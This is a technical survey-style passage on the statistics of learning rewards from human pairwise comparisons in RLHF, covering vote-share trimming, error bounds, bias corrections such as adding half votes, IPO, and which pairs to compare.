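Trimming never moves the share further from the true p, provided the assumed range is right. Zhang and Ying prove this by cases. A share inside the interval does not change. A share above 1−Δ moves down to 1−Δ. Since p is at most 1−Δ, this brings the share closer to p without passing it. Likewise, a share below Δ moves up to Δ. Because the inverse link is increasing, the estimate of x also moves towards the true difference or stays the same.

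Wang and colleagues arrive at nearly the same procedure in a different way. When the votes collected so far leave the reward of a new trajectory uncertain, their program has evaluators compare it with one fixed reference trajectory. It estimates the reward difference as the x between −H and H for which σ(x) is closest to the observed share, then passes that estimate to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as a reward. For a symmetric link, this is equivalent to trimming. For an asymmetric link, it is safer because the estimate cannot leave the range. Under the Weibull link with H = 3, trimming at Δ and 1−Δ turns a unanimous vote for the second item into a difference of 7.5, which is outside that range.

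Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a network of agents, such as robots or traffic signals, each of which learns from people's comparisons of what happened in its own neighbourhood. They trim vote shares to keep the updates stable and also, they write, to make the method more robust to noisy or inconsistent annotations. The first reason is sound, but the second is true only in a narrow sense. Trimming limits the error when chance makes a panel unanimous, but it does not correct for careless evaluators who turn an 80 per cent majority into a 70 per cent one, because both shares lie well inside the interval.

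### Choosing the range

Nobody observes rewards, so a developer has to assume a value for H. Dai and colleagues calculate theirs by assuming that each step's reward lies between −R and R, and that each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. The total discounted rewards of two T-step trajectories then differ by at most 2R(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). This bound is valid but can be very loose. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ten steps, it is about 13, which makes L about 450,000 for the logistic link.

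If H is too small, the developer underestimates large reward differences, and adding evaluators does not help. For example, if the true difference is 3.89 and the developer assumes H = 2, trimming cuts the correct share from 0.98 to 0.88, and the estimate is 2. For differences larger than H, the developer learns only which option is better, as with noiseless evaluators. A policy with equal chances of gaining 2.5 and losing 5 therefore looks neutral, because the gain and the loss are both recorded as 2.

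If H is too large, the harm comes from panels that are unanimous by luck. The following table shows the effect on the pair A and B, whose true difference is 1.39, when ten evaluators vote and the program trims according to different assumed ranges.

| Assumed H | Average estimate of x | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
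| 10 | 2.29 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 3.36 | 5.81 |

The estimate at H = 2 is good partly because two errors happen to cancel. From H = 3 upwards, the whole increase comes from the 11 per cent of panels that are unanimous, each of which contributes the full value of H. With a hundred evaluators, this increase disappears and the average estimate is about 1.4 for every assumed range from 3 to 20, but an assumed range of 1 still gives an estimate close to 1. A developer with few evaluators per comparison may therefore do better with a range that is slightly too narrow, while one with many evaluators can safely use a wide range.

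Zhang and Ying's experiments used a much narrower range than their theory prescribes. They trained a simulated agent to collect rewards on a five-by-five grid in 20-step attempts, with 1,000 simulated evaluators per comparison. For H = 20, the logistic formula gives a Δ of about two in a billion and an L of nearly 500 million. They instead trimmed at 0.001, which corresponds to a range of 6.9 and an L of about 1,000. In a panel of 1,000, a threshold of 0.001 is one vote, so trimming changed only the unanimous panels and treated each as if one evaluator had dissented.

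They also trimmed at 0.001 for the Weibull link, where the effect is asymmetric. The program could record an improvement of up to 9.4 from changing the policy, but it recorded any deterioration larger than 3.3 as 3.3. Their algorithm still earned a higher average return than the best baseline, 2.13 against 1.72, so the distortion was evidently tolerable on this task. It would be more worrying on tasks where rare failures are severe.

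### Answers that almost everybody prefers

The assumption of a modest reward range is hard to defend for many real comparisons. If one answer to a sum is right and the other wrong, or one is fluent and the other gibberish, practically every attentive evaluator will choose the better one. A range that includes such pairs might have to be 10 or more, and if no evaluator would ever choose the worse answer, no finite range is correct.

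Ranking researchers have a partial way around the same difficulty. *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos, 2023) assumes that the Bradley-Terry strengths of any two items that are compared differ by at most a constant factor φ. The paper relates this condition to the difficulty of estimating small probabilities. Since a reward is the logarithm of a strength, the condition amounts to H = ln φ, and L becomes φ + 2 + 1/φ. The condition applies only to pairs that are compared, so two items may be very far apart as long as a chain of closer comparisons connects them.

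A chain of comparisons can help a great deal. Suppose two items differ by 10. A panel of 100 evaluators comparing them directly will be unanimous more than 99% of the time, and a unanimous result reveals little about the size of the gap. If four other items lie between them at equal intervals, five comparisons with a difference of 2 each cover the same distance, and L is only 9.5 for each. But the evaluators must judge five pairs, the errors of the five estimates accumulate, and the sum is meaningful only if reward differences add along the chain.

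During policy training, intermediate items are often unavailable because the pairs are whatever the policy produces. Altering a policy slightly does not ensure that its outputs are close in quality either. The same language model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so two nearly identical policies can produce a pair with a very large reward difference. Some researchers have turned to algorithms whose guarantees for the trained policy avoid the exponential constant.

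### Replacing the log-odds with a bounded function

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the use of log-odds causes the problem. They are concerned with how near-unanimous preferences affect the trained policy. Developers usually train a policy to earn a high average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the model before preference training. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. It is meant to prevent the policy from changing too much based on limited evidence.

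If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the policy that maximizes this objective gives A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)). With a strong penalty of τ = 5, a reward difference of 1.39 raises this probability from 50 to 57 per cent, and a difference of 3.89, where 98 per cent of evaluators prefer A, raises it to 69 per cent. If every evaluator prefers A, the Bradley-Terry model requires x to be infinite. The probability of A is then 100 per cent whatever τ is, so the penalty has no effect.

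A small sample of labels can be unanimous even when the true preference is not. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference probability of 0.80, where a few data points can easily all favour the same answer. At that probability, three evaluators all agree 52 per cent of the time. With one label per pair, every observed share is 0 or 1. They also object to the weight that log-odds give to small changes in probability near 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the log-odds by about as much as going from 0.50 to 0.67.

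They expect the problem to be worse for direct preference optimization than for training with a reward model. In theory a reward model should also assign infinite differences to unanimous pairs, but in practice developers regularize it, so it underfits the data and the rewards stay finite. This keeps the penalty effective, which is also the purpose of trimming.

Their remedy starts from a more general objective, in which the policy is chosen to maximize the average of Ψ(p) minus the same penalty. Here p is the probability that an evaluator prefers the policy's answer to one drawn from a comparison policy, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average of Ψ(p) for an answer is its reward minus the average reward of the comparison policy's answers. That average reward does not depend on the policy being trained, so the objective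 has the same solution as ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead set Ψ(p) = p, which can't exceed 1, and call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classes IPO as free of any preference model because its objective uses the preference probabilities directly.

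In the example with two answers, let the comparison policy also give each answer half of the time, and let everybody prefer A. A's average preference probability is 3/4, because it is compared with itself half of the time and counts as winning half of those comparisons. B's is 1/4. The best policy then gives A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5/τ)), which is 99 per cent for τ = 0.1, 62 per cent for τ = 1 and 52 per cent for τ = 5, so the penalty again limits how strongly the policy favours A.

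Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with three answers and a dataset of three votes, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. Direct preference optimization ended up always choosing a at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it has no language, no human evaluators and no network that generalizes from one pair to another. The researchers leave language models to future work.

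A bounded Ψ also discards information about how large a reward difference is. Suppose a policy's answer has a reward 2 higher than a plain answer's in 60 per cent of cases and 6 lower in the other 40 per cent. The policy's average reward is 1.2 below that of the plain answer, yet under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 53 per cent of the votes. IPO with a weak penalty would favour this policy, because once an answer is bad enough to lose nearly every vote, making it worse barely reduces the policy's share of the votes.

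The trimmed log-odds are also bounded and never decrease, so they are another possible choice of Ψ. With H = 3 and τ = 5, unanimous votes for A would move its probability to 65 per cent instead of 100. Trimming preserves the true reward differences within the assumed range, including the loss of 6 if H is at least 6. The identity function needs no assumed range, but it is close to proportional to the reward difference only when the vote is nearly even.

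## How the error falls with the number of evaluators per comparison

Trimming keeps the estimate of x finite. How close the estimate comes to the true difference depends mostly on M, the number of evaluators per comparison. Zhang and Ying give a guarantee in their Lemma 1. Write x̂ for the estimate, which is the inverse link applied to the trimmed share. If the M evaluators vote independently, then

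mean of |x̂ − x| ≤ L√(2 ln M / M) + 2H/M²,

mean of (x̂ − x)² ≤ 2L² ln M / M + 4H²/M².

Each mean is over repeated panels of M evaluators who judge the same pair. H is the reward range, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse link. The second term in each bound quickly becomes negligible as M grows. With H = 3 and M = 100, it adds 0.0006 to the first bound. The rest of each bound shrinks roughly like 1/√M because the logarithm grows slowly, so halving the error takes about four times as many evaluators.

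### The proof of Lemma 1

1. Record each vote for A as 1 and each vote for B as 0. The observed share is the average of M such numbers, and its mean over repeated panels is exactly p.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 strays from its mean. The chance that the share misses p by more than t is at most 2e^(−2Mt²). Pick a small probability δ and set t = √(ln(1/δ)/M). The limit becomes 2δ², which is no more than δ as long as δ is at most one half. So the share lies within t of p with probability at least 1 − δ.
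3. Trim the share. Trimming never moves it further from p, so the trimmed share also lies within t of p.
4. Apply the inverse link. Both p and the trimmed share lie between Δ and 1−Δ, where the inverse link magnifies an error by at most L. The error in x̂ is therefore at most L√(ln(1/δ)/M), unless the rare failure in step 2 occurred.
5. Add the failures. Even then, x̂ and x both lie between −H and H, so the error is at most 2H. Failures have probability at most δ, so they add at most 2Hδ to the mean error. Setting δ = 1/M² turns ln(1/δ) into 2 ln M and gives the first bound. Squaring the two error limits before averaging gives the second.

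With M = 100, for instance, δ is one in 10,000 and t is 0.30. For the logistic link with H = 3, L is 22, so the bound on the mean error is 6.7.

The printed proof omits the factor 2 in Hoeffding's inequality and swaps the labels of the normal case and the failure case when it combines them, but neither mistake changes the result. Dai and colleagues restate the lemma for panels of two or more evaluators, with the labels in the right order. They also bound the mean fourth power of the error, which gives more weight to rare large errors. In the notation used here, their bound is 4L⁴(ln M)²/M² + 16H⁴/M², so the failure term shrinks faster than the main term by only a factor of (ln M)².

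Step 5 also needs a symmetric link. Under the Weibull link with H = 3, where a trimmed estimate can be as large as 7.5, the error can reach 10.5 instead of 6. Correcting this would enlarge only the small second term.

### A bound without the logarithm

Lemma 1 is correct, but its bound is loose. For a panel of 100 evaluators the bound is 6.7, which exceeds 6, the largest error that any estimate between −3 and 3 can have. The bound falls below 6 only when the panel has more than 130 evaluators. In Zhang and Ying's grid experiment, the bound would be about 57 million with the L that their theory prescribes, yet the agent learned well.

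A shorter argument, which does not appear in their paper, gets rid of both the logarithm and the failure term. A single vote has variance p(1−p), so the mean squared error of the share is exactly p(1−p)/M. Trimming never increases the error of the share, and the inverse link magnifies what is left by at most L. Both facts hold for every panel, including the unlucky ones, so we can square the error and average:

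mean of (x̂ − x)² ≤ L² p(1−p)/M.

A mean absolute error never exceeds the square root of the mean squared error, and p(1−p) is at most 1/4. Hence

mean of |x̂ − x| ≤ L√(p(1−p)/M) ≤ L/(2√M).

This argument doesn't use the limit of 2H, so it works for asymmetric links too. The new bound is smaller than the main term of Lemma 1 by a factor of 2√(2 ln M), which is about 6 for a panel of 100 and 7 for a panel of 1,000.

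Hoeffding's inequality is suited to cases where a developer wants every one of ten thousand estimates to be close at the same time. This requires controlling rare large errors, which adds a logarithmic factor to the bound. Zhang and Ying's convergence proof, however, uses only the two averages in Lemma 1, so the factor √ln M in their final rate could probably be removed too.

The next table compares both bounds with the actual error for the pair A and B, where p is 0.80. It uses the logistic link with H = 3, and every figure is a root mean squared error.

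| Evaluators M | Bound from Lemma 1 | L/(2√M) | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 0.079 |

The 1/√M rate is right, but even the better bound is more than four times too large.

### The standard error

To predict the actual error, replace L by the slope of the inverse link at p itself. For the Bradley-Terry model that slope is 1/(p(1−p)). The share has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/M), and multiplying the two gives

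standard error of x̂ ≈ 1/√(M p(1−p)).

The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates over repeated panels. The delta method approximates it by treating the inverse link as a straight line over the range where the share is likely to fall. This range narrows as M grows, so the approximation becomes accurate.

For A and B, the formula gives a standard error of 2.5/√M, which is 0.79 for ten evaluators, 0.25 for a hundred and 0.079 for a thousand. When a hundred evaluators split 80 to 20, the estimated reward difference is 1.39, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.90 to 1.88.

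Lopsided pairs need far more evaluators. Setting the standard error to 0.5 and solving for M gives M = 4/(p(1−p)).

| True difference x | Preference probability p | M for a standard error of 0.5 | Expected votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 38 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 226 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1,622 | 4.0 |

The last column explains the third. When p is close to 1, the standard error is nearly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of dissenters, so a standard error of 0.5 requires about four dissenters. At a difference of 6, about 1,622 evaluators are needed to expect that many. If six of them dissented instead of four, the estimate would drop by 0.41.

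The formula also slightly understates the error when so few evaluators dissent. At x = 6 and M = 1,622, about one panel in 55 is unanimous, and the estimates from the remaining panels have a standard deviation of about 0.54.

With a large panel, another formula could not estimate the log-odds much more accurately. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) uses a bound from Jacob Wolfowitz. The bound extends the Cramér-Rao inequality to polls in which the votes so far can determine when to stop. The inequality gives the smallest possible variance of an unbiased estimate, meaning one whose average over repeated panels equals the true value. Under Wolfowitz's bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate of a function of p, times the average number of votes, is at least the function's squared slope times p(1−p). For the log-odds, the squared slope is 1/(p(1−p))², so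 the product is at least 1/(p(1−p)). With M votes, the variance is therefore at least 1/(M p(1−p)), the square of the standard error above.

The same quantities determine the error when a program fits rewards for many items at once. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study maximum likelihood when every pair that evaluators compare receives the same number of judgments, M. With many items, the error in one item's reward is approximately the sum, over its opponents, of the observed share minus the true preference probability p, divided by the sum of the link's slopes, p(1−p), over the same opponents. For an item with one opponent, whose reward is already known, this reduces to (share − p)/(p(1−p)), the delta-method error for a single pair.

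Gao and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood attains the smallest possible total squared error in large samples, but the spectral method, a popular alternative that scores items using a random walk across the comparisons, does not. They assume that the gap between the best and worst items stays bounded, as Zhang and Ying do with H.

### Why the bound grows like e^H and the error like e^(H/2)

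At the edge of the reward range, where x = H, the product p(1−p) equals 1/L under the Bradley-Terry model. The standard error there is

√(L/M), which grows roughly like e^(H/2),

while the bound L/(2√M) grows like e^H. The bound is larger because it combines the steepest slope of the inverse link with the largest sampling error of the share. The slope is steepest at the ends of the range, but the share varies most at p = 0.50, and no pair is in both places. With H = 6, the slope at the edge is 405, a hundred times what it is in the middle. But the share of a panel judging such a pair varies only a tenth as much as the share of a panel judging two equal answers.

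For a standard error of 0.5 at the edge of a range of 6, the developer needs 1,622 evaluators per comparison. Guaranteeing the same error would take about 164,000 evaluators using L/(2√M) and about 22 million using Lemma 1.

The number of evaluators needed still grows exponentially with the reward difference. To keep the standard error at the edge constant, M has to grow in proportion to L, so each further unit of reward difference multiplies M by nearly e. A tighter proof cannot remove this growth, because it comes from how few evaluators prefer the lower-reward option when the difference is large.

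### Bias and variance

The mean squared error is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value. Averaging over many pairs, as Zhang and Ying do, reduces the random part of the error but not the bias.

In a panel of ten, eight votes for A give an estimated reward difference of 1.39. A ninth vote would raise it by 0.81, but losing one of the eight would lower it by only 0.54. The inverse link gets steeper as the vote share approaches 0 or 1, so an extra vote for the favourite moves the estimate more than a missing one does, and the estimate is too large on average.

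The second-order term of a Taylor expansion gives the size of this effect. It is half the second derivative of the inverse link times the variance of the share:

bias ≈ (2p−1)/(2M p(1−p)).

The sign follows the sign of 2p − 1, so the estimate exaggerates the reward difference whichever answer is ahead. At p = 0.80, the formula gives 1.875/M, which is 0.19 for ten evaluators, 0.019 for a hundred and 0.0019 for a thousand. (With ten evaluators and trimming at H = 3, the exact bias is 0.15.)

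For a single pair judged by a hundred people, a bias of 0.02 is negligible compared with the standard error of 0.25. If a developer averages the estimates from a thousand such pairs, all with the same true difference, the standard error of the average falls to 0.008, but the bias remains 0.02 and becomes the larger error.

Zhang and Ying bound the bias by the mean absolute error from Lemma 1, so their bound shrinks only like 1/√M, apart from the logarithm. This rate is too slow in the middle of the range, where the true bias shrinks like 1/M, but it is correct at the trimming limits.

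If a pair's true reward difference is 3 and estimates are trimmed at H = 3, the share of evaluators who prefer the higher-reward item exceeds the limit of 0.953 in about 48 per cent of panels of a hundred. Trimming sets the estimate in those panels to exactly 3. The other panels give estimates below 3, and no estimate can be above 3 to offset them, so the average estimate is about 2.85.

For large panels this clipping bias is about −0.4 times the standard error, or −0.4√(L/M). Increasing the panel from a hundred to ten thousand people still leaves a bias of −0.02, though it would reduce the ordinary bias a hundredfold. A developer with large panels can avoid the clipping bias by setting H somewhat above any difference likely to occur, so that even the most lopsided pair rarely reaches the limit.

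### Adding half a vote to each side

No formula applied to a fixed number of votes can remove all of the bias. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) makes this point about the logarithm of a probability.

No estimator based on M votes is unbiased for the log-odds at every p. An estimator assigns one number to each possible count of votes for A, from 0 to M, so its average over panels is a polynomial in p of degree at most M. That polynomial stays finite as p approaches 0 or 1, whereas the log-odds goes to minus or plus infinity.

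But a small change removes most of the bias. J. B. S. Haldane and Francis Anscombe both proposed it in 1956. If k of the M evaluators choose A, add half a vote to each side before taking the logarithm:

x̂ = ln((k + ½)/(M − k + ½)).

Adding c votes to each side changes the estimate by about c(1−2p)/(M p(1−p)) when M is large. The original bias was (2p−1)/(2M p(1−p)), so the two cancel exactly when c = ½, and the remaining bias shrinks like 1/M². This cancellation is specific to the logistic link. Under the probit or Cauchy link, the amount to add would depend on p, which the developer does not know.

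When ten evaluators vote eight to two, the estimate falls from 1.39 to ln 3.4, or 1.22. If the true difference is 1.39, this makes the estimate worse for that vote, but the average estimate over all possible votes gets closer to 1.39.

| Evaluators M | Average estimate, trimmed at H = 3 | Standard deviation | Average estimate with half votes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 0.78 |
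| 100 | 1.41 | 0.26 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.388 | 0.079 | 1.386 | 0.079 |

The true reward difference is 1.386. The correction has little effect with a thousand evaluators, but with ten it removes more than 90% of the bias and slightly reduces the spread.

Medical and psychological statisticians use this correction when they compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*, a statistics page from the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, collects references that recommend it. Some researchers add 0.5 only when a count is zero. *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios from logistic regression* (1985) compared the two methods on every possible outcome in sets of small tables. Always adding 0.5 usually gave both lower bias and lower mean squared error.

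Zhang and Ying's grid experiment uses the other approach, since its trimming changes only unanimous votes. With panels of 1,000, the choice makes little difference for ordinary pairs, but with ten evaluators per pair, the half vote would be better under the Bradley-Terry model.

Half votes also keep the estimate finite without an assumed range. A unanimous panel gives ln(2M + 1), which is 3.0 for ten evaluators, 5.3 for a hundred and 7.6 for a thousand. This is the largest estimate a panel can produce, so the correction fails for very lopsided pairs. If the true difference is 4, panels of ten are unanimous 83 per cent of the time, and the average corrected estimate is only 2.8. The calculation showing that half votes remove the bias relies on both answers getting at least a few votes.

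### Polling until enough people dissent

The bias disappears if the number of evaluators can vary. Mendo observes that no fixed sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every p, so he uses the votes collected so far to decide when to stop.

The developer first chooses a whole number r, at least 2. Evaluators vote one after another until r of them have chosen A, which takes N_A votes. A fresh group then votes until r people have chosen B, which takes N_B votes. If N_B is the larger number, the estimate of x is

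1/N_A + 1/(N_A + 1) + … + 1/(N_B − 1),

and if N_A is larger, the two exchange places and the sum gets a minus sign. With r = 6, a typical result at p = 0.80 would be N_A = 8 and N_B = 30. The sum then runs from 1/8 to 1/29 and comes to 1.37.

The average of this estimate over repeated polls is exactly the log-odds, and its variance is below 1/(r − 1.25) for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Choosing r = 6 therefore guarantees a standard error below 0.46 without any assumption about H. A poll takes r/(p(1−p)) votes on average. With r = 6, that is 24 votes for two equal answers, about 38 for A and B, and about 2,430 at a difference of 6. The average number of votes grows with x exactly as the fixed panel sizes did, but the developer does not have to know x in advance to collect enough votes.

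The procedure is awkward for human evaluators, who would have to vote in sequence instead of all at once. It also never ends if nobody would choose the worse answer. A practical version would need a limit on the number of votes, which would bring back some bias.

### One evaluator per comparison

When M = 1, the observed share is always 0 or 1. Trimming at H = 5 moves it to 0.0067 or 0.9933, and the inverse link turns these into −5 and 5. The estimated reward difference is therefore always as large as the developer considers possible, even if the two answers are nearly equal.

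Suppose a developer collects one vote on each of many pairs of answers, all with a true reward difference of 1, and averages the estimates. The better answer wins 73.1 per cent of the votes, so the average is 5 × 0.731 − 5 × 0.269, or about 2.3. Adding more pairs makes the average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 1.

In general, the average is H(2p − 1), which equals H·tanh(x/2) under the Bradley-Terry model. It no longer depends on the inverse link, and H only scales it. With H = 5, a true difference of 0.5 averages to 1.2, a difference of 2 to 3.8 and a difference of 4 to 4.8. Small differences are recovered at about two and a half times their true size, while large ones bunch together near 5.

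With H = 2, small differences would be nearly right on average, since a true difference of 1 would average 2·tanh(½) ≈ 0.92, but a difference of 4 would average only 1.9. Adding half a vote to each side does not solve the problem either. Each single vote then gives ln 3 or −ln 3, about ±1.10, and a true difference of 1 averages 0.51. Any rule for single votes can give only two values, so its average is linear in p and cannot match the log-odds, which is not linear, at every p.

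Additional evaluators help slowly at first. The next table keeps the true difference at 1 and H at 5.

| Evaluators M | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

A second evaluator does not change the average estimate. Two evaluators either agree, which gives 5 or −5, or disagree, which gives 0, and the average stays the same because p² − (1−p)² = p − (1−p). The second vote reduces the variance, but so would a vote on another pair.

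Lemma 1 holds for M = 1, where the error bound is 2H because ln 1 is zero. With H = 5, the bound is 10, which already follows from the range. Single votes are still informative, but a program has to combine them across pairs before it applies the inverse link, or fit a reward model to all of them together.

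## More evaluators per comparison or more comparisons

A developer who can afford 1,000 votes could collect ten on each of 100 pairs or one on each of 1,000 pairs. Ten votes per pair is better if the developer inverts the link separately for each pair, because single votes make small reward differences look far too large. One vote per pair is usually better if the developer trains a reward model on all the votes together.

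### How a reward model pools single votes

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one answer cites a source and the other does not. The answers are otherwise equally good, and one evaluator votes on each pair. The reward model has a single parameter θ, the reward for citing a source. If the answers with sources win 731 votes, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the votes) is

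731 ln σ(θ) + 269 ln σ(−θ).

The slope of the log-likelihood is 731 − 1,000σ(θ), which is zero at θ = ln(731/269), or 1.00. The votes come from 1,000 different pairs, but the calculation treats them as votes from one panel of 1,000 evaluators, so the standard error is only 0.07. Inverting each vote separately with H = 5 and then averaging gave 2.3 for the same share of votes. The fitted model averages the votes before inverting, which removes nearly all of the bias.

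Real rewards depend on more than one property. The simplest general model describes each answer by d numbers, called features, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. Let z_i be the features of the first answer in pair i minus those of the second, and let y_i be 1 if the evaluator chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. The reward difference is θ·z_i, where θ is now a list of d weights, and the log-likelihood is

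Σ [ y_i ln σ(θ·z_i) + (1 − y_i) ln σ(−θ·z_i) ].

This is the training loss from the first section with its sign reversed and summed over pairs. At the maximum,

Σ (y_i − σ(θ·z_i)) z_i = 0,

so the actual and predicted votes balance for every feature. No term requires a second vote on any pair. The votes determine the weights as long as the differences z_i between them vary in all d directions. If some combination of features never differs within a pair, the developer can change its weight freely without changing any predicted vote.

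Without shared features, every answer needs its own score, and a single vote per comparison is much less useful. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, give the exact condition for a unique, finite estimate. For every way of splitting the answers into two groups, at least one answer in each group must have won a vote against an answer in the other. Two answers compared only once, by one evaluator, don't meet this condition, because the winner has never lost and its estimated lead is infinite.

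*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating 130 separate scores. A typical reward-modelling dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N answers, with each answer appearing once. Estimating a separate score for each answer would require on the order of N ln N comparisons, which for 80,000 answers is about 900,000 instead of 40,000. The reward model still works because it predicts each reward from a numerical representation of the text, and similar answers have similar representations.

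### Which pairs to compare when every item has its own score

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies how accurately n votes can determine the scores of d items. It assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, every score lies between −B and B, and the scores sum to zero. Its bounds are minimax, meaning they describe the worst-case error of the best possible estimator.

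With d items and n votes, the squared error summed over all items is at least of order d²/n, whichever pairs the developer chooses. Maximum likelihood reaches this rate if the developer chooses the pairs well. The squared error per item is then of order d/n, so twice as many items require twice as many votes for the same accuracy.

How well a set of pairs works depends on the comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that evaluators compare. The next table gives an example with 100 items of nearly equal quality and 9,900 votes. The errors come from applying the standard error formula for a single comparison and adding the errors along the graph.

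| Comparison graph | Pairs compared | Votes per pair | Standard error of the least certain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path: each item meets only its neighbours in a line | 99 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Barbell: two groups of 50, all pairs within each group, one pair between them | 2,451 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Star: one item meets all the others | 99 | 100 | 0.28 |
| Complete: every item meets every other | 4,950 | 2 | 0.20 |

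On the path, the difference between the first and last items is the sum of 99 estimated differences, each with a standard error of 0.2, and their variances add. On the star, any two items are at most two comparisons apart. The complete graph gives the smallest error even though each pair gets only two votes. Two voters judging equal items agree half of the time, and when they do, the log-odds estimated from that pair alone are infinite. The complete graph still gives a small error because each item takes part in 198 votes, and every indirect route between two items adds some information about their difference.

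The barbell has many more pairs than the path, but only one of them, with about four votes, compares an item in one group with an item in the other. If those two items are equally good, all four evaluators agree one time in eight, and the estimated gap between the groups is then infinite. More comparisons within the groups would not fix this.

Shah and colleagues measure such bottlenecks by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the share of votes on each pair. The error bound for maximum likelihood is proportional to d/(λ₂n), so a bottleneck raises the bound by making λ₂ small. For complete and star graphs, the total squared error grows like d²/n. For paths, cycles and barbells, it is between d³/n and d⁴/n according to the bounds. In simulations with the probit link, errors were likewise lowest on complete and star graphs and highest on paths and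 barbells.

A complete graph needs at least one vote for each of its d(d−1)/2 pairs, so Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse expander when votes are scarce. In an expander, each item is compared with only a few others, but no large group of items is nearly cut off from the rest. The error shrinks at the same rate as with the complete graph. A star, which compares every other item with one central item, also needs few pairs, and Wang and colleagues' fixed reference trajectory produces one. But a star works poorly if the central item is far better or worse than the others, because nearly every vote then goes the same way.

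A chain of comparisons helps to measure a large reward difference, but it only adds errors when the items are of similar quality. The reward range also affects the upper bound of Shah and colleagues. For the Bradley-Terry model with H = 2B, the constant in that bound contains a factor of L²/4, which is about 120 at H = 3. The bounds reliably show how the error changes with n, d and the graph, but they predict its size poorly.

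### The bound for rewards with shared features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend the analysis from separate item scores to weighted sums of d features. They take the features as given, for example from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. With one vote on each of n pairs, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

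error ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

C is a fixed number that the paper does not specify. The error is the root mean square error in the recovered reward differences, taken over the pairs that evaluators judged. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic link on the reward range and equals 1/L = 1/(e^H + 2 + e^(−H)). If feature vectors have length at most a and weight vectors have length at most b, then H = 2ab. The printed lemma has ab in the exponents, but it should have 2ab, as in the proof, because the difference between two rewards can be twice as large as either reward.

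The proof bounds e, the root-mean-square error in the recovered differences. Because of the curvature of the log-likelihood, this error makes the average fit worse by an amount of order γe². Chance variation in the votes can make wrong weights fit better, but only by an amount of order e√((d + ln(1/δ))/n). The maximum likelihood estimate fits the votes at least as well as the true weights do, so the gain from chance must be at least as large as the loss from curvature. Dividing both by γe gives the bound.

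For 50 features, 1,000 votes, H = 3 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5C. If most pairs are nearly even, the usual large-sample approximation is 2√(d/n), or 0.45. As in Lemma 1, the worst-case slope accounts for much of the gap.

If M people judge each pair independently, nM replaces n in the bound, because every vote adds one term to the log-likelihood. The bound is therefore identical for 1,000 pairs judged once and 100 pairs judged ten times. However, it covers only the judged pairs. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, and the two designs differ in how accurately the model scores those.

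Labels taken from one person's ranking are not independent. To train the language model InstructGPT on human preferences, OpenAI had a labeller rank K answers to a question, then split the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs. Four answers give six pairs, but all six labels come from one ranking. In Zhu and colleagues' error bound for such data, the sample size n is the number of rankings, not pairs. They also show that, in large samples, fitting a model to whole rankings is more accurate than splitting them into pairs.

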